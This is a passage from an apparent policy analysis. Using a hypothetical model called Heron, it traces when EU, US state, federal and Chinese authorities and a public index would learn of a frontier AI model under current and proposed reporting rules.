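| March 1 | Training begins | EU notification due by March 14, if the duty covers unfinished models | No further report |
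| June 15 | Engineers start using Heron | Summaries to California and New York may mention it, New York's by July 30 | All four learn of the internal use |
| October 15 | Selected customers get access, some in Europe | A public report names Heron, and the EU receives a model report | Heron appears in the public index |
| December 1 | General release | No new report if the model is unchanged | The index shows public access |
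| March 1, 2028 | Retrained version under the same name | New American reports only if the company's framework calls the change substantial | New version number and entry |

New York and California would be certain to learn of Heron eight months earlier than under the present rules. The EU would gain four weeks if its notification duty already covers unfinished models, and up to eight months if it doesn't. The federal government might hear about Heron at any stage through voluntary cooperation. The Chinese authorities would read about it in October, when the public does. A Chinese company with the same release date would have to apply for its filing between July and October, given the usual wait of two to five months.

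The difference is greater if the company shelves Heron in September. Under the current rules, no public document would have to mention it. New York and California might have received a sentence about it in July, or nothing. Under the changed rules, all four authorities would have had a record of it since February, and the public index would list Heron on December 15, six months after the engineers started using it.

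If the company deliberately hid Heron and trained it in its own data centre, neither set of rules would get it onto the register on time. Under the changed rules, Illinois could still discover it in 2028, when an auditor would trace the largest jobs on the company's clusters and might find one without a number.
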